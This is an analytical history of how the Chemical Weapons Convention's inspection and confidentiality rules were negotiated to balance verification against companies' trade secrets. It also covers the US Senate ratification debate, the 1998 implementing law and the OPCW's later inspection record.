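The treaty's wording is even better evidence. In December 1990 Cooper listed techniques for protecting sensitive sites, including removing sensitive papers from office spaces, covering displays and equipment, logging off computers, turning off "data-indicating devices", and using random selective access. The final treaty has almost the same list, in places with nearly identical wording. Cooper may have been repeating language already in a draft, so the resemblance doesn't prove that he or his government wrote the clause. But it strongly suggests that the negotiators took most of the list from people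 whose main concern was military secrets.

The final rules also treat national security secrets and trade secrets differently. The treaty expressly allows a state to take the measures necessary to protect national security, while it protects a company's trade secrets under the more general heading of confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The shorter timetable for declared chemical plants is further evidence that the negotiators wrote the longer one mainly for other sites.

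The associations had less at stake in challenge inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment expected few of them at declared chemical plants, because a government was unlikely to "waste" one on a site that the OPCW could already visit routinely. When industry representatives met the negotiating committee on 25–27 June 1991, the agenda covered the routine inspection system and technical matters such as the schedules and sample analysis. It did not include challenge inspections, although the four governments submitted their text on them less than three weeks later.

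The rule that the industry most plausibly influenced lets hosts limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals. It closely resembles the protection companies wanted during routine visits, and it isn't among the techniques Cooper listed. But a defence ministry might also want to keep the composition of an explosive or a rocket fuel secret, so the associations may be only partly responsible even for this rule. In challenge inspections, chemical companies mostly benefited from protections that governments wanted for themselves.

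The distinction was less clear for defence contractors, which had both commercial and military secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment advised them to weigh the fairly low chance of a challenge inspection against the high cost of preparing for one.

### The American argument over search warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. The government generally needs a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the search will uncover evidence of a crime. A treaty cannot override this protection. Most companies were likely to consent to inspections, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a few might refuse, and that a lawsuit could delay the treaty and embarrass the government.

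American law had two possible solutions for routine inspections. One was an exception for closely regulated industries. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed safety inspectors to enter mines without a warrant, because mining was notoriously dangerous and the law provided for regular inspections. It was doubtful that chemical companies were regulated closely enough to qualify. In 1986 Dow Chemical lost a case against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had photographed one of its plants from the air, but the court found that chemical firms had some constitutional right to privacy. Edward Tanzman, a legal scholar at Argonne National Laboratory, suggested that the government could strengthen its position by regularly inspecting the declared plants itself. The industry would have hated this plan, which meant thousands of American inspections to justify a much smaller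 number of international ones.

The other solution was an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of a crime if the government has chosen the business under a general and neutral plan. The Supreme Court had approved such warrants for workplace safety inspections in 1978. Tanzman doubted they would work for the treaty's routine visits, since the OPCW would choose plants partly by how easily the plants could make weapons. Other lawyers thought the courts would be more lenient with an international treaty than with a domestic regulation.

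Neither solution suited a challenge inspection, which begins with a suspicion. If the site's owner refused entry, American officials would need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. The best evidence might come from another country's intelligence service, which would not want to reveal it in an American court. Applying for the warrant would also take time, and a challenge inspection depends on speed.

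The American negotiators therefore insisted on a reference to constitutional rights. Under the final text, the inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations regarding proprietary rights or searches and seizures. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States would not violate the treaty if a judge refused a warrant on constitutional grounds and the owner then kept the inspectors out. The government would still have to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

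Most of the routine inspection rules contain no similar clause, so routine inspections, though milder, raised a harder constitutional question than challenge inspections did. Congress had to address that question in the law that implemented the treaty.

The clause also applies to other countries, so another government could cite its own constitution to restrict access. The treaty forbids a state to use the clause to conceal a violation, but inspectors who cannot enter a building may be unable to tell whether a state is doing so. A judge who refuses a warrant has found only that the evidence is too weak to justify a search, and there may still be a violation at the site.

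### Hidden evidence and refused access

At a seminar in England in September 1992, Sergei Batsanov, the Russian ambassador who had chaired the negotiating committee in 1991, spoke of "weakened challenge provisions", according to the *Confidential Conference Notes* (1992). He mainly argued that the detailed checks on stockpile destruction might be excessive, especially given how weak the challenge inspections had become.

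The timetable supports his description. A state learns the location of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands, and it doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the landing. A violator therefore has 24 hours to move weapons without having to keep any record. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be one the state compiles itself.

How much this matters depends on the quantity of weapons involved, and experts disagreed about what quantity was militarily significant. At the same seminar, Kathleen Bailey, an American analyst, put it at 100 tons of agent, while John Bartlett, an adviser at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, put it at 1,000. If each lorry carries 20 tons, a violator would need five loads to move the first amount and fifty to move the second. A government could easily send away five lorries in a day, but fifty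 would be much harder to hide from satellites, particularly if the accusing state knew when to look.

If the hosts move the weapons, inspectors may still find residue in their samples. The greater danger is that the hosts will use managed access to keep inspectors out of the contaminated room. They could call the room a military secret, offer a partial look from the doorway, and use up the 84 hours arguing about further access.

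Supporters of managed access can reply that a refusal is itself evidence. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and it must record any rejection of the accusing state's observer. Because the report goes to every member state, a violator may hide its weapons by refusing access, but the other members will learn that it refused.

This reply works only if honest states rarely refuse access. Suppose other governments think there is a 25 percent chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse access to the crucial building nine times out of ten. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating to 75 percent if an honest state would refuse one time in ten, but to only about 38 percent if an honest state would refuse half the time.

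In the early British trials, hosts with no chemical weapons resisted so stubbornly that they looked guilty, so a refusal from them would have been little evidence of guilt. Random selection and covers let such hosts protect their secrets without refusing outright. Managed access may therefore make a refusal more suspicious, because an honest state has less reason to refuse. The American constitutional clause weakens this effect, since a refusal that follows a judge's ruling may have nothing to do with guilt.

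Even a very suspicious refusal doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The executive council must review the report and consider whether the state has broken the treaty, but in the 1992 compromise, negotiators deliberately left out any requirement for a formal verdict. Governments that wanted to punish a state for blocking an inspection would have to persuade the rest of the council to act, probably without proof of what was in the building.

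## How the OPCW was to keep companies' information secret

Covers and escorts protect trade secrets only at the plant. But companies also had to send figures to their governments every year, and inspectors took reports back to The Hague. Most of the treaty's rules for this information are in its Confidentiality Annex, and national law covers much of the rest.

Suppose a British company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year. Because thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, the company must declare that amount to the British government, which passes it on to the OPCW. A competitor might like to know the figure, and other OPCW member states may want to see it.

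### From the company to its government

The treaty obliges each government to collect the data but lets it decide how. National law also determines what happens to an official who leaks the data. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) described several countries' laws in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, a paper for a seminar in Beijing. In Britain, anyone who unlawfully disclosed a company's data could go to prison for up to two years, and in South Africa for up to ten. British law allowed disclosure without the company's consent in some cases, including criminal investigations and public emergencies. German authorities could use the data only for the purpose they had received them for.

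Tanzman and Kellman recommended that companies mark their confidential data to match the OPCW's own labels. They also recommended giving companies a chance to object before officials released anything the companies had marked, and possibly a right to appeal to a court. Governments were free to ignore this advice, which could leave companies with little protection in countries with weak trade-secret laws.

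American companies worried that rivals, including foreign ones, could obtain their data under the Freedom of Information Act, and they wanted Congress to exempt everything they considered confidential.

### Inside the OPCW

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may demand only the minimum information it needs to do its work. When the British declaration arrives, staff must check whether it contains anything confidential. In the 1991 draft that Greco examined, information was confidential if the state that supplied it said so, or if the OPCW's director-general judged that a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. Companies could not designate information as confidential themselves, so the thiodiglycol maker would have to ask the British government to do so for its figure. Greco doubted that the annex should give companies a direct role, and suggested obliging governments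 to take companies' views into account.

The OPCW labels confidential information Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. In its guidance, the OPCW (2008) tells national officials to consider how much harm disclosure could do, including to a company, and how much advantage it could give someone else. By that test, a drawing of a secret process presumably deserves a higher label than a yearly production total.

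Only staff who need the figure for their work may see it. An official planning an inspection of the British plant would qualify, but a colleague who monitors the destruction of old shells would not. The OPCW must also, as far as possible, keep information in a form that does not directly identify the plant. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be the most effective protection, because it is hard to limit access to data within a multinational organisation. But somebody has to know the address to send inspectors there, and if Britain had only one thiodiglycol producer, a file on British thiodiglycol would identify the company without naming it.

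Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the data they need for their mandate, and they may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance. Staff must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. Each staff member also signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW (2015) includes a standard version of this agreement in its collected legal texts.

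The annex sets no time limit on the duty of silence, but the agreement inspectors sign expires after five years. A manufacturing process can stay valuable for much longer. A former inspector who sold one in the sixth year would still be breaking the treaty's rule, but the OPCW could no longer rely on the agreement he had signed.

### Where the rules came from

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the treaty contains the annex "in response to suggestions from the world chemical industry", but did not say which association had suggested which rule. The surviving documents from Geneva contain more about what governments did. In February 1989, seven months before the associations announced their permanent forum in Canberra, a report to the Conference on Disarmament already included guidelines on confidential information and a draft classification system.

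| Subject | February 1989 papers | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of information | Verification relies on confidential data only when necessary | OPCW demands only the minimum it needs |
| Classification | Four categories, from public information to data that never leaves the plant | A classification system, with the details left for later |
| Access | Need to know | Need to know |
| Plant names | Code numbers possible for the most sensitive files | No direct identification of the plant, as far as possible |
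| Staff secrecy | Agreements last for an agreed time after employment | Agreements last five years after employment |
| Breaches | Inquiries, appeals and possible loss of immunity | Investigation, punishment, possible loss of immunity and a commission for disputes |

Most of the annex's main ideas had therefore been written down by early 1989. In a paper from the same year, France proposed collecting the confidentiality rules in a single annex. The paper has a higher document number than the February report, so it was probably written later. Greco considered the French draft better in some respects than the version under discussion in 1991. For instance, it distinguished between kinds of breach and covered the duties of national governments more fully.

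The negotiators modelled some of the ideas on older rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (Feakes, 1998), a report on a workshop of officials, scholars and industry representatives in the Netherlands. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants, and its statute forbade staff to disclose industrial secrets. Its standard agreement with governments also allowed it to collect only the minimum information it needed about a plant.

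The chemical associations may still have influenced the rules, as they had been meeting the delegates since 1987. Participants at the workshop were told that effective protection for business information had been a condition of the industry's support for the treaty. There is good evidence that the industry wanted such rules and that governments knew it, but it is much harder to show that the industry wrote any of them.

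The negotiators never finished the classification system. Greco had suggested including it in the annex, which would have given states an additional guarantee. After states had signed the treaty, the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW worked out the practical arrangements. It put the classification system in a separate confidentiality policy instead, along with detailed procedures for breaches. The member states were to approve the policy at their first conference. They can change it without amending the treaty, and the OPCW (2017) has published a second revision. Companies that supported the treaty in 1993 did not yet know exactly how the OPCW would classify their data.

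### Inspectors from competing companies

Many inspectors would come from the chemical industry, and some who hoped to return to their old employers might be tempted to bring useful information with them. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a similar danger where a government owned or controlled its chemical industry, since an inspector with links to that government might pass information to the state's firms.

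The treaty protected companies' information mainly by letting states vet the inspectors. The OPCW had to send its members a list of proposed inspectors within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and each state could bar anyone it distrusted from inspecting on its territory. A state could also reject an inspector later, but the rejection took effect only after 30 days, so the state could not use it to delay an inspection that was about to begin.

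Vetting was already common in arms control. As Greco noted, the IAEA needed a state's approval for each inspector it sent to that state, and the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe both let a state have inspectors removed. But a government can't tell from an inspector's name and career history what that person will do after leaving the OPCW. A government with something to hide might also use vetting to keep out the most capable inspectors.

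Some analysts wanted to bar inspectors from working in private industry for at least five years after leaving the OPCW. This would have directly addressed the temptation to take secrets to their next employer, but it would have made the job unattractive to mid-career chemical engineers. The annex's five-year secrecy agreements are milder because they restrict what former inspectors can say but not whom they can work for.

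Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a scientist at the State University of New York, preferred that the OPCW train its inspectors from the beginning rather than recruit them from industry, so that their first loyalty would be to the organisation. Such inspectors would have no former employer in the industry to help. At first they would probably be worse at recognising a valuable process, and also at noticing that a reactor did not belong in a pesticide plant.

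Another proposal was to offer inspectors permanent careers. People on short contracts have to think about their next job, where they might be tempted to use companies' secrets. A career service could also move inspectors to desk work when they tired of travelling. The Office of Technology Assessment liked the idea but warned that the OPCW might not be able to afford many permanent posts.

The Office of Technology Assessment reported that no government or plant operator had ever complained that the IAEA had leaked a trade secret, although Western Europe and Japan had been very worried about this when the agency was founded. The CMA concluded that there was "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW could protect business information too. The IAEA's record doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because the agency tracked only a few nuclear materials and the chemical market was more competitive.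 A company may also never learn that an inspector gave away its secret, so the lack of complaints doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

### Punishing a leak

If an OPCW staff member discloses confidential information, the director-general can investigate and impose disciplinary measures. For a serious breach, he can also waive the person's immunity from prosecution. International officials normally have this immunity so that governments cannot threaten them over their work.

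A waiver achieves little unless the suspect is in a country willing and able to prosecute. If he has gone home, and his government owns the company that received the secret, a trial is unlikely. One suggested remedy was to require every member state to prosecute such inspectors or extradite them. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a danger in being too aggressive, because a state violating the treaty might intimidate honest inspectors with false accusations of espionage.

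The annex also provides for a commission to settle disputes over confidentiality. In the draft that Greco described, the commission dealt with breaches involving both a member state and the OPCW, so a company would have needed its government to take up the case. Feakes reported that member states set up the commission in December 1997. Its members decided to keep their registry at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, outside the OPCW, because OPCW staff might be a party to a dispute. Some members were independent experts, but others had close links to their governments. The commission still exists. The OPCW's list of its documents, *Confidentiality Commission*, includes operating procedures revised in November 2022.

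### Compensation for a stolen secret

Punishing the inspector would not undo the company's loss. Some American companies thought they should be able to claim damages if an inspector stole or accidentally revealed something valuable. The industry wanted a simple administrative procedure for settling such claims.

The treaty did not provide a way to compensate companies for leaked information. According to Greco, the 1991 draft annex expressly excluded the OPCW from responsibility for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The final treaty gives the OPCW legal immunity, which the Office of Technology Assessment understood to rule out lawsuits against the organization. A company would have to seek compensation from someone else, and the Office considered who that might be.

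A company could sue an inspector for stealing its secrets if the director-general waived his immunity. But the company would have difficulty identifying the guilty member of the team and connecting him to the rival that benefited. Even if the company won, the inspector might not have the money to pay damages. The rival probably would, but the theft would be just as hard to prove.

The US government could certainly pay companies for stolen secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court had ruled that trade secrets are property, which the government may not take without compensation. Lawyers disagreed about whether this applied to a theft by an international inspector. Some argued that the government had taken nothing, because the inspector was acting outside his mandate and it had no direct responsibility for him. Others argued that the government had deliberately exposed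 companies to the risk for the sake of national security, and might even use a search warrant to get the inspectors in. The second argument seems fairer to the companies, which could not refuse the risk. But a company that won on that argument would still face sovereign immunity, the rule that the government cannot be sued for damages without its consent, which Congress would have to give by law.

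Congress could also create the administrative procedure the industry wanted, but it would have to decide how much proof to require. No claim would succeed if a company had to show exactly how its secret got from the inspector to the rival, but if it had to show very little, taxpayers would end up insuring companies against every kind of industrial espionage. The agency suggested requiring a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the claim was more likely true than false, and perhaps also proof that the company had tried to protect its secret.

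Even this standard could be very hard to meet if the agency was right that inspections add only slightly to espionage. If inspectors were responsible for one in twenty thefts at inspected plants, a company trying to show that an inspector was probably the thief would need evidence more than 19 times as likely to turn up if he was guilty as if someone else was. A rival's product appearing soon after an inspection would rarely be enough.

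Some proposals did not rely on a single government to compensate companies. Under one, the inspected state would settle a company's claim and recover most of the money from an international fund. If Germany paid a company $10 million and the fund covered 90 percent, the fund would repay Germany $9 million. The United States was expected to provide about a quarter of the OPCW's budget. If it provided the same share of the fund, it would pay about $2.25 million towards the German company's loss, with no direct influence over how such claims were decided. The advantage was that every member would have a financial reason to make sure the OPCW enforced its rules. Chemical companies could also have insured each other, but they were unlikely to agree to pay for damage caused by inspections that governments had imposed on them.

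In 1993 both the international fund and the American law were still undecided. The industry had obtained detailed rules to prevent leaks, but compensation depended on what each country put in its own law.

### What other governments could not see

Rules that hide a company's data from its competitors also hide the data from other governments, which may want it in order to judge whether a country is complying with the treaty. The 1989 guidelines stated that members should routinely receive the data they needed to be assured of each other's compliance, but did not specify which data.

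Feakes recorded that by 1998 declarations on industrial plants contained less detail than those on chemical weapons and, unlike them, did not automatically go to other members. A government suspicious of the British thiodiglycol plant would therefore depend heavily on the OPCW's inspectors. It could request a challenge inspection, but it would have to explain its suspicion, and the best evidence might be the plant's own figures, which it would not automatically have received.

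National totals were supposed to help because members could compare one country's exports with another's imports. But governments used different rules for mixtures that contained only a little of a listed chemical. For example, one country might ship 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 10 percent thiodiglycol and report an export of 10 tonnes. If the buyer's government ignores mixtures that weak, it reports no import. The two reports would then differ by 10 tonnes even though nobody had done anything wrong, and a real diversion could produce the same gap.

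The secrecy also extended to matters unrelated to business. In the treaty's first year, two states besides the United States and Russia declared that they had chemical weapons, but the OPCW could not name them publicly. Participants in the 1998 workshop thought this damaged the OPCW's credibility. They also heard that the confidentiality rules were meant mainly to protect business information, and never to keep chemical weapons programmes secret.

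The OPCW had some reason to be cautious at the start. It had to convince governments and companies that it could keep their information secret, and it could relax its rules later more easily than it could recover from an early leak. Some governments might also have been slower to admit to a stockpile if they had expected immediate publicity.

The IAEA's history suggests that too much secrecy can also be a serious problem. Greco observed in 1991 that leaks from the agency had been few and minor, and that the main worry had become whether it was telling its members enough about the spread of nuclear weapons. After the discoveries in Iraq and the events in North Korea and South Africa in the early 1990s, governments wanted to know more about each other's compliance. The IAEA obtained more information and broader access in return for strict confidentiality rules and managed access. It used a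 single class of confidential information, while the OPCW had three, and workshop participants heard that too many internal barriers could make an organisation inefficient.

A Swiss account of the treaty's first year suggested that companies might have less to fear from openness than they had thought. Protecting business information had not been a problem as long as a plant decided before the inspection what was really secret. In the Swiss view, an accidental leak of what companies sent to the OPCW should not seriously harm them. If that is generally true, the OPCW could share more industrial data with its members with little harm to the companies. It is less likely to be true of a small specialty firm whose declared output and plans reveal most of its business.

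Governments also disagreed about whether an inspected state had a right to read the notes that inspectors made during a visit. A company would want to check that the notes contained none of its secrets. But the notes might also record how cooperative the hosts had been and how to conduct the next inspection, and a government that was cheating could use them to prepare for it.

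## Ratification and the record since 1997

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993 but could not join until two thirds of the Senate agreed, which took more than four years. In September 1996 the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty shortly before a planned vote. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had just warned senators about "illusory" arms deals. In *Still Rudderless*, a critical 1999 review of the treaty's first two years, Smithson accuses both Clinton and Dole of playing politics with it.

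The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. In the final weeks, senators argued at length about how it would affect American companies. Opponents presented themselves as defenders of small firms, which they said the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) did not represent.

### The business hearing

Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and devoted a hearing on 15 April to its effects on business, which is recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Fred Webber, the CMA's president, brought a letter of support that his board had signed the day before. He said that protecting confidential information had been the industry's "top priority" in the negotiations, and that it had succeeded. Only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports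 and accept routine inspections, and most belonged to CMA members.

Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, told the committee that the treaty would hand American secrets to foreign competitors "on a silver platter". A week earlier James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had called the inspections "a godsend" for foreign intelligence agencies and the companies they helped. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing from the Senate's Republican Policy Committee (RPC), repeated his warning two days after the hearing.

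Helms also quoted Will Carpenter, who had led the CMA's work on the treaty, as saying in January 1989 that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber replied that the negotiations were still going on when Carpenter said this, and that Carpenter now thought the protections were good enough.

That was a fair answer, but Carpenter had said that companies would lose secrets under an effective treaty. If they no longer expected to, either the negotiators had found protections that did not hinder inspectors, or the inspectors would see less. Both had happened to some extent. Keeping drawings in a locked container hardly hinders an inspector, but giving a Schedule 3 plant five days' notice of a visit can.

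The most technical evidence against the treaty came from Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. She described government trials in which analysts identified key ingredients of some classified rocket propellant formulas by testing soil and water from just outside the production buildings. At one chemical plant, analysts could detect a batch at least three weeks after production ended. At another, they used outdoor samples to identify the product and some details of the process, including intermediates and reducing agents.

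The result from the second chemical plant is the most relevant to the treaty because the analysts there used only the standard method, gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. The propellant trials combined several techniques, most of which treaty inspectors would not use. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would manage inspections of American companies, answered that escorts had procedures to control what the instruments revealed. Bailey said these procedures would not stop an inspector from secretly collecting a sample, for instance in a device disguised as a ballpoint pen. She was probably right, but a contractor or delivery driver could collect the same soil without joining an inspection team.

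### Whether small firms opposed the treaty

Opponents said the treaty would burden as many as 8,000 companies, including brewers, soap makers and food processors. The Clinton administration put the number at about 2,000. According to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a fact sheet from the White House working group on the treaty, about 1,800 of these would only have to tick a box showing their range of output.

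Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, expected the rules to cover 11 facilities under Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3, plus up to 1,800 companies that made unscheduled organic chemicals. He said breweries, oil refineries and plastics makers were exempt, although the treaty's members still had to approve some of the exemptions.

The administration's figure is more convincing because it followed from the treaty's thresholds. Many companies on the opponents' list bought chemicals without making them, and most buyers had nothing to declare. Forbes had a point about one of his examples, the makers of ballpoint pen ink. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, so an ink maker that used enough of it would have to declare it.

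However, the administration probably understated the work involved. The Commerce Department estimated that the forms would take 2.5 to 9 hours per chemical. Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned businesses, said a company might need hundreds of hours to find out whether it used the chemicals.

Both sides claimed the support of small business. *Business backs the CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes endorsements from the drug and biotechnology associations and from SOCMA, whose 260 members were "typically small businesses". It also quotes an official of the National Federation of Independent Business, who said that reports of the federation's opposition were "100% incorrect". Kearns replied that the federation's members were mostly businesses such as lunch counters and insurance agencies, which the treaty would not affect.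 His objection was reasonable, since the position of an association with nothing at stake is weak evidence of what those with something to lose thought.

The same objection applies to some of the companies that opposed the treaty. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, said he would postpone a large expansion because he did not know what inspectors might demand. Biden said routine inspections would not apply to Spears's company. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, said in a letter that it would have to report substances including chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid. None of these three is on the treaty's schedules or is an organic chemical.

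Sterling Chemicals wrote that preparing for and managing a single inspection would cost it at least $200,000 to $300,000, and that it doubted its secrets would be safe. But the day before, another Sterling executive, Virgil Waggoner, had signed the CMA's letter supporting the treaty. The company may have had these worries and still wanted the treaty, or its managers may have disagreed.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, was the best witness for the small firms. Dixie belonged to the CMA and made specialty organic chemicals in batches, so the treaty clearly covered it. Johnson supported the treaty's aim, took no position on whether it would work, and did not think the declaration would be a great burden. He was concerned about the inspection. Like other specialty producers, Dixie had developed its own processes and depended on keeping them secret. Johnson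 said that an inspector who watched one of his reactors would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and that Dixie would lose its advantage in that product forever.

Johnson probably overstated what an inspector would learn from a reactor whose gauges the company had covered, though the Monsanto trial had shown the danger was real. Reinsch promised his department would help Dixie agree in advance on which areas and procedures to keep hidden from inspectors. Inspections of plants like Dixie's also would not begin for at least three years.

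Even then, a visit was unlikely. If the maximum of 20 inspections a year were spread evenly over the about 1,900 American producers of Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals in Biden's breakdown, each would have about a 1 percent chance of a visit each year, roughly five times the chance implied by the earlier estimate of 10,000 plants. Johnson asked whether members could raise the limit. Biden wrote to him in May that they could in theory, but that this was very unlikely and the United States would oppose it.

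The hearing shows some disagreement among the CMA's members, even though the association supported the treaty. The member with the clearest objection was the kind of specialty producer that had the most to fear from an inspection. The hearing does not show that small chemical firms as a group opposed the treaty.

### The trade at risk

The CMA also wanted to avoid the penalties for staying out. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and would eventually ban trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with them. American negotiators had wanted these penalties in order to pressure other governments, but the penalties would apply to American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty.

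In 1996 the CMA estimated that this could cost its industry as much as $600 million a year in exports. At the hearing Senator John Kerry mistakenly put the threatened business at $600 billion, a thousand times the CMA's figure. More importantly, Webber corrected the 1996 estimate. The CMA now estimated that $500 million to $600 million of trade was at risk, including imports as well as exports.

The difference matters because a company that can't import a chemical may be able to buy it at home. The RPC cited the CMA's own upper estimates of $227 million in exports, or 0.38 percent of American chemical exports, and $426 million in imports. The committee argued that domestic producers would eventually replace the lost imports, and that their gains might offset the lost exports.

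Helms thought even $227 million was too high. He said a single pesticide, Amiton, accounted for more than half of it, and most of the buyers were in countries that had not ratified the treaty. If so, less than $114 million of the remaining exports would be affected. Webber could not answer immediately and promised an analysis, but it was not ready when the committee printed the record.

Webber said that his greater fear was for the rest of the industry's $61 billion in yearly exports. Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with non-members, and he thought other countries might follow. His worry was plausible, but he gave no estimate of the likely loss. The direct losses alone were too small to explain the CMA's long support for the treaty. Companies that sold all over the world may have cared more about the risk that Germany or Japan would come to see them as unreliable suppliers.

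### The limits that Congress added

The Senate attached conditions to its approval. Congress did not pass the law needed to put the treaty into effect until October 1998. An earlier attempt failed because the House added a measure that the Senate did not vote on. The final law contains several limits that are not in the treaty.

| Limit | What it does | Who sought it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Inspectors may not send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad | The Senate, as a condition of ratification |
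| Refusal | The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security | Both houses of Congress, with the administration's defence |
| Warrants | If an owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant | Treaty critics and the administration, largely because of the Constitution |
| Mixtures | Companies need not report mixtures with less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical | Congress |

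Smithson wrote that the chemical industry had not asked Congress or the administration for measures to reduce the monitoring of its plants. She was sympathetic to the CMA and did not document the claim, but independent evidence supports part of it. American industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a threshold of 30 percent for mixtures, and Biden said at the hearing that 30 percent was the figure under discussion. The higher threshold went well beyond what the industry had accepted.

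American law could exempt a substantial plant. If a factory makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture that is half phosphorus trichloride, the mixture contains 500 tonnes of the chemical, more than twice the threshold for inspection. A 30 percent rule would require the factory to declare the mixture, but American law does not.

The ban on sending samples abroad is closer to what companies wanted, since they had long preferred analysis at the plant. But senators seem to have added it to answer the treaty's critics. Nine days before the vote, Kearns mentioned an agreement to keep the analysis in the United States and dismissed it as inadequate because a corrupt government would find another way to get samples. The idea was therefore already under discussion, most likely as a concession to doubtful senators.

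The president's power to refuse an inspection is more useful to a weapons laboratory than to a pesticide company. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* pointed out that this power directly contradicts the United States' promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere on its territory. Some officials called the provision standard wording that no president would use. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, replied that its only effect would then be to encourage other countries to copy it.

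The rules on warrants settled the legal question that had worried the negotiators. An owner may refuse an inspection for any reason or none. The government can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant if the inspection is routine, but it needs a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. The judge must issue an administrative warrant promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it under the treaty's procedures.

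Helms had complained that the administration would not require criminal warrants for challenge inspections, while Reinsch said it would always get a warrant if an owner refused an inspection. Webber did not mention warrants in his statement for the CMA. At the hearing, Biden accused the critics of inconsistency, saying they would call the treaty unconstitutional if it had no role for warrants, but complained that Iran would use the same excuse if it did. Bailey answered that both objections were true.

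The same law gave companies several things they had asked for. It exempts their confidential data from the Freedom of Information Act, with exceptions such as data the treaty requires the government to pass on. It also lets a company sue the US government if an OPCW inspector takes its secrets, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government tries to get redress through diplomacy.

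Once a company has presented a basic case that an inspector took or revealed its information, the government has to disprove it. The court can consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. These rules are easier on companies than the standard the Office of Technology Assessment had suggested, which would have required them to prove that an inspector was probably responsible. But companies still have to sue, and the industry had wanted a simple administrative procedure.

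These protections do not hinder inspectors, because they apply to what happens to information after the OPCW or the government has it. The industry apparently did not request the provisions of the 1998 law that most obstruct inspections.

### What the inspections have shown

By mid-June 1999, the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, 120 of them at commercial plants, according to Smithson. Few or none of those 120 inspections can have been in the United States, because it had still not declared its chemical industry. The law was 18 months late, and government departments then spent months arguing about who would be in charge. Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections at home until the United States filed its declaration.

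The early record therefore provides very little evidence of whether the treaty protected American trade secrets, but it shows that a government can do more than companies to delay inspections. The CMA had helped to test the declaration forms before the Senate voted, but they then went unused for years.

Commercial inspections later became routine. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 a year, which is still few for a system that covers several thousand plants.

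The best-known breach of confidentiality at the OPCW concerned its inquiry into the 2018 attack at Douma, in Syria, and did not involve a company. In February 2020 the organisation published an investigation which found that two former inspectors had disclosed confidential information about the inquiry. The case shows that the secrecy rules cannot stop a determined insider, but the inspectors acted because of a dispute over the inquiry's findings, and the material would have been useless to a rival manufacturer.

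The 1998 law requires the president to report to Congress every year on inspections in the United States, including possible industrial espionage, misconduct by inspectors and companies' claims of lost trade secrets. These reports are a better way to learn about leaks from American companies than waiting for a scandal, but they can cover only the losses that companies notice, and part of each report may be classified.

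No government had requested a challenge inspection by the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary in 2022. Forbes and Bailey had feared that foreign governments would use these inspections to spy on American companies, which did not happen. But the lack of requests is also a problem for the treaty's supporters, who had regarded the inspections as the main way to catch a cheat at an undeclared site. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, and governments may also have decided that a request would cause a diplomatic quarrel and give the suspect too much time to hide the evidence.

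### How other governments copied the limits

Two governments soon told José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, that they would adopt the American ban on sending samples abroad. Smithson thought others would follow, some because they resented a weaker standard for the United States and some because they had weapons to hide.

The ban matters most when a test at the plant is inconclusive. The inspectors' instruments compared samples with a database that was still incomplete, and governments had insisted on reducing what the instruments could do. An outside laboratory can analyse the structure of an unknown chemical thoroughly. American law allows a laboratory in the United States to do this, but other governments might not trust an American analysis of an American sample, and the US government would certainly not trust a suspected violator to test its own samples. Some officials proposed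 giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory. Smithson considered this unrealistic, because the OPCW's members would have to approve the equipment and many had already voted to restrict simpler instruments.

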